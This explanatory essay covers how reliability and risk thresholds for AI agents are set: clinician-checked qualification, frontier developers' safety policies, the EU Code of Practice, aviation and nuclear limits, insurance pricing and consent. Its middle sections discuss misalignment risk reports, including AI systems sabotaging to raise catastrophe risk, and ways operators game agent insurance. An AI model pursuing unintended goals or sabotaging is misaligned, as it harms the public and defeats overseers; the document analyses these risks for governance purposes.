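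The results assume that clinicians are right on 90% of the cases they review, but the study didn't measure this. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if clinicians were right on 80.5% of them, and Sonnet 5 would if they were right on 67.7%. Cases that are difficult for agents may also be difficult for clinicians, so clinicians' accuracy on these cases could be well below their usual accuracy. This is another form of shared failure, and a firm can measure it by having clinicians review the cases.

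The procedure deals with some of the missing conditions for calibration by limiting approval to one version of an agent, with particular tools, on one kind of work. If any of these changes materially, the firm has to run the agent again. Chatrath and colleagues don't claim that the reliability will hold if the cases change, and they recommend monitoring after deployment. Their method also requires the target to be chosen beforehand.

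The structural method is much less suitable for rare disasters. A 76% target allows 24 wrong audits in every 100, while the target in the worked example allows one serious failure in 100 million tasks. Even 375 cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.8%.

The optional CVaR limit has the same weakness. The firm would estimate CVaR from the second set of cases, then resample those cases many times to get an upper bound. The medical study didn't try this. Agent B, which loses £2,000 on 1 invoice in 10,000, has a 96% chance of processing 375 invoices without a loss. If it does, every resample will contain only zeros, so the upper bound will be zero, although the true CVaR of the worst 1% is £20. Chatrath and colleagues tell firms to report how many cases the tail estimate is based on, and to record "insufficient evidence" when there are too few.

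## Who decides how safe is safe enough for AI agents

A hospital that uses Scale AI's qualification procedure must first choose a reliability target. That choice determines how much harm other people may suffer, so it matters who makes it. For the most capable AI models, developers mostly make this choice themselves, and they rarely use numbers.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a chemical weapon, at which the developer should add safeguards.

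Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds when AI companies had capability thresholds but no clear limits on risk. They thought risk thresholds were better in principle, because these limit harm directly, but that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended choosing a risk threshold first, using it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without more safeguards, and then relying mainly on tests of those capabilities.

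Suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that criminals use its model to cause £100 million of damage. If 20 groups each try once a year, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If safeguards block 99% of attempts, up to 1 in 200 of the rest can succeed. The developer could require those safeguards once the model succeeds in more than 1 in 20,000 simulated attacks, and stronger ones above 1 in 200. Both thresholds depend on the guess of 20 attempts a year. With 200, they would have to be ten times as strict.

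A threshold chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after paying for an expensive model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of that risk. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge both effects and want risk estimates to inform decisions without automatically determining them.

Capability tests have since become less decisive. In the change log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the top threshold for hacking ability. Even a clear test result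 doesn't show whether the safeguards on a model past the threshold are good enough. That depends on the remaining risk, so developers have to estimate that risk anyway.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

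Under the Code, a developer defines measurable tiers for the main systemic risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that don't reveal a model's full abilities, and people who bypass the safeguards.

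This margin has the same purpose as a factor of safety, but the Code doesn't specify its size. The Code also allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as ranges of probability and damage. The developer therefore chooses the criterion, the margin and the number, if there is one.

The drafters might have avoided a fixed margin because of problems like those Anthropic had with one. An early version of the company's policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its techniques.

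The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not to the systems that firms build with them. The model's developer should consider the software that others are likely to add, but if a firm turns the model into an invoice agent, the Code sets no limit on how often that agent may fail.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore challenge a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable, but it has no published number to compare the risk with.

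### What developers promise

OpenAI's policy is the closest to a tail target. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open up new ones. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development. Written as a chance constraint, P(L > t) ≤ q, the policy gives a value for the harm threshold t but none for the allowed probability q. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the 2025 version didn't yet specify the responses to Critical capability.

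Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety when its models reach certain capabilities. For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, the argument should show that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The company's own evidence is about probabilities and averages, although this sounds like a worst-case target. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include the claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) The report's risk model starts from a mean, "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm", according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

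Anthropic gives its overall risk ratings in words, not numbers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first two reports. Readers can't tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also use capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company judges whether its safeguards are adequate for a model that reaches one, and the framework sets no numerical limit on risk.

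Competition weakens these promises. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The 2026 version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

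The argument about pausing is reasonable for one company but gives a poor result when every company uses it. Suppose ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add one percentage point. Only a limit on the total would prevent this, and no single developer can impose one. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are adequate.

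For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers models past the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's honesty about what it can't promise, but points out that its reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

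Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to block their review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

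### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries set numerical safety limits. Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should be at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a member of the public's risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between those figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

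An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the FAA's target has a 3 in a million chance of such a failure each year. That is about a thirtieth of the British risk limit for someone living near a nuclear plant, but the ratio doesn't show how much safer flying is. The American figure is the risk of a failure on an aircraft that may carry hundreds of people, while the British one is the risk to a single person.

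| Source of the limit | Condition for going ahead | Numerical limit on probability | Type of criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | Risk is acceptable under the developer's own tiers, with a margin | None | The developer chooses |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | None | Chance constraint without a probability |
| Anthropic | Executives approve a report that weighs risks against benefits | None | Judgement, partly about expected harm |
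| Google DeepMind | Safeguards are adequate for the model's capabilities | None | Judgement |
| FAA | Catastrophic failures are rare enough | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Chance constraint |
| ONR | Risk to any one person is low enough | 1 in 10,000 a year | Chance constraint for each person |

Showing that an agent meets one of these numbers would take a lot of testing. By the rule of three, a firm that processes 100,000 invoices a year would need about 3 billion tests without a serious failure to show that its yearly chance of having one is at most 1 in 10,000.

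A regulator can also use a risk threshold without asking each company to prove that it meets it. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate, according to Koessler and colleagues, who want AI developers to set capability thresholds in much the same way.

### Who should choose the number

Developers know most about their models and can react quickly when a test reveals a new danger. But they earn the revenue and pay for the safeguards, while much of the harm would fall on other people. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes both technical and moral judgement. They argue that under the AI Act, neither the safety engineers nor their managers should make the moral judgement alone, because it should reflect what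 society finds acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds. Regulators answer to the public, but they depend on developers for much of their information, and developers may replace a model before a rule about it takes effect.

Standards bodies can bring developers, customers and officials together. Gipiškis and colleagues note that engineers in mature industries may only need to look up a threshold in a standard that legislators have approved. The researchers don't expect this to be possible for general-purpose AI. A committee on agents would lack the long record that structural engineering committees had, and it might hear little from the people an agent could harm, who seldom have the time or money to attend meetings.

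These positions are easier to reconcile if one body sets the limit and another shows that the agent meets it. Setting the limit mainly requires public legitimacy, while producing the evidence requires access to the agent. A regulator could set the limit and leave the developer to prove compliance, as in aviation. But developers can't yet prove compliance by testing when the limit concerns rare disasters. A regulator who set a very strict limit would have to keep most agents off the market, accept a judgement in place of a measurement, or require firms to restrict what the agents can do.

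### Charging for risk

An insurer could price the risk instead. An operator would then let an agent act whenever the benefit exceeded the charge, much as in Hand's negligence test. The charge would be the agent's mean loss, plus the insurer's costs and profit. But the insurer must also be able to pay its claims in its worst year. If a thousand firms used agent C and one shared fault made it fail at all of them, the insurer would owe £50 million at once, a hundred times what it expects to pay in a year.

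Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging for each action that has consequences outside the agent, such as issuing a refund. The contract names a safe alternative to each action in advance, and the charge reflects how much riskier the action is than the alternative. The operator also commits a reserve budget. If an action doesn't fit within the budget, the system switches to a safer action or asks a person. The budget is a fixed limit, so pricing doesn't completely replace fixed limits.

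Chen lists five ways an operator could cheat:

- split a large action into small ones that cost less in total
- choose the "safe alternative" after seeing the charge
- spread actions over several sessions, accounts or related companies
- use a model whose commands are often unusable, so that they fail before the insurer prices them
- insure a reliable model and then run a worse one

In one of Chen's examples, a customer-service agent issues refunds. The operator pays nothing on the first $100 refunded in each account or session, and 50 cents on every dollar after that. Refunding $3,000 in one session would cost the operator $1,450, but refunding $100 in each of 30 sessions would cost nothing. Chen proposes adding up all the refunds under the same owner and charging 50 cents on every dollar, which comes to $1,500 however the operator divides them.

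If an insurer treats unusable commands as safe and charges nothing for them, an operator can lose less money with a model that produces them than with a reliable one. In Chen's simulations, the average charge for an action was about $7,131. Suppose a successful action earns the operator $1,350 and an unusable command costs it $500 in lost business. A reliable model then loses the operator about $5,780 per step, while a model that produces only unusable commands loses it $500. One model, Kimi-K2.5, produced unusable commands in all six runs of a small pilot and about 36% of the time in a larger test. At the 36% rate, the operator would lose about $3,900 per step, still less than with the reliable model. Chen would send each unusable command to a person and charge a fee. In this example, a fee of at least about $5,280 would remove the incentive to use a failing model.

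The example probably overstates the danger. In Chen's model, assuming the failures don't benefit the business, an operator gains from unusable commands only if the average action already costs more in charges than it earns. In that case, the operator would do even better by switching the agent off.

A penalty deters an operator from lying about its model only if it is at least the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. If lying saves £10,000 and the insurer catches 10% of cases, the penalty must be at least £100,000. If the insurer can never detect the lie, no penalty is large enough. A penalty can't take more than a firm owns, so penalties are a weak deterrent against disasters that would bankrupt the firm that caused them. Chen stresses that a contract can prevent cheating and still allow safety failures, for instance when an outsider tricks the agent.

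### Consent and who bears the risk

Insurance can compensate people after a loss, but it doesn't give them a choice beforehand about accepting the risk. The firm keeps any savings from agent B, but the agent's £2,000 errors may fall on suppliers who don't know that the firm uses an agent. The firm could make this fairer by repaying the suppliers in full, which it couldn't do if an error killed someone.

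Suppose an agent that sorts urgent medical requests causes one death a year among a million patients. The average risk is 1 in a million, the level that ONR calls broadly acceptable for nuclear plants. But if the agent fails only on requests in a language that 1,000 of the patients speak, each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying from the agent's mistakes, which is ten times the level ONR calls unacceptable.

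An operator can prevent this by limiting the average harm within each group g:

$$\max_g\;\mathbb{E}[L\mid g]\;\le\; m$$

This is a mean target within each group and a worst-case target across groups. As with any worst-case target, somebody has to choose what it covers, and a small group that nobody lists separately may get little protection. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the American oil and gas industry, where facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

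Consent can justify a higher risk for someone who understands it and has a real alternative. Structural engineers allow for this by setting a higher limit on a person's risk of death when the risk is more voluntary. A patient who could choose a human receptionist might reasonably accept the agent's mistakes in return for a faster answer. A supplier who learns about the agent only after losing £2,000 had no chance to accept or refuse the risk.

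The EU's Code doesn't give people like that supplier a vote either. It lists public consultations and interviews, including with vulnerable people, among the ways a developer might gather information about a risk. The developer must also state whether outsiders influence its decision to release a model, but it may answer that they don't.
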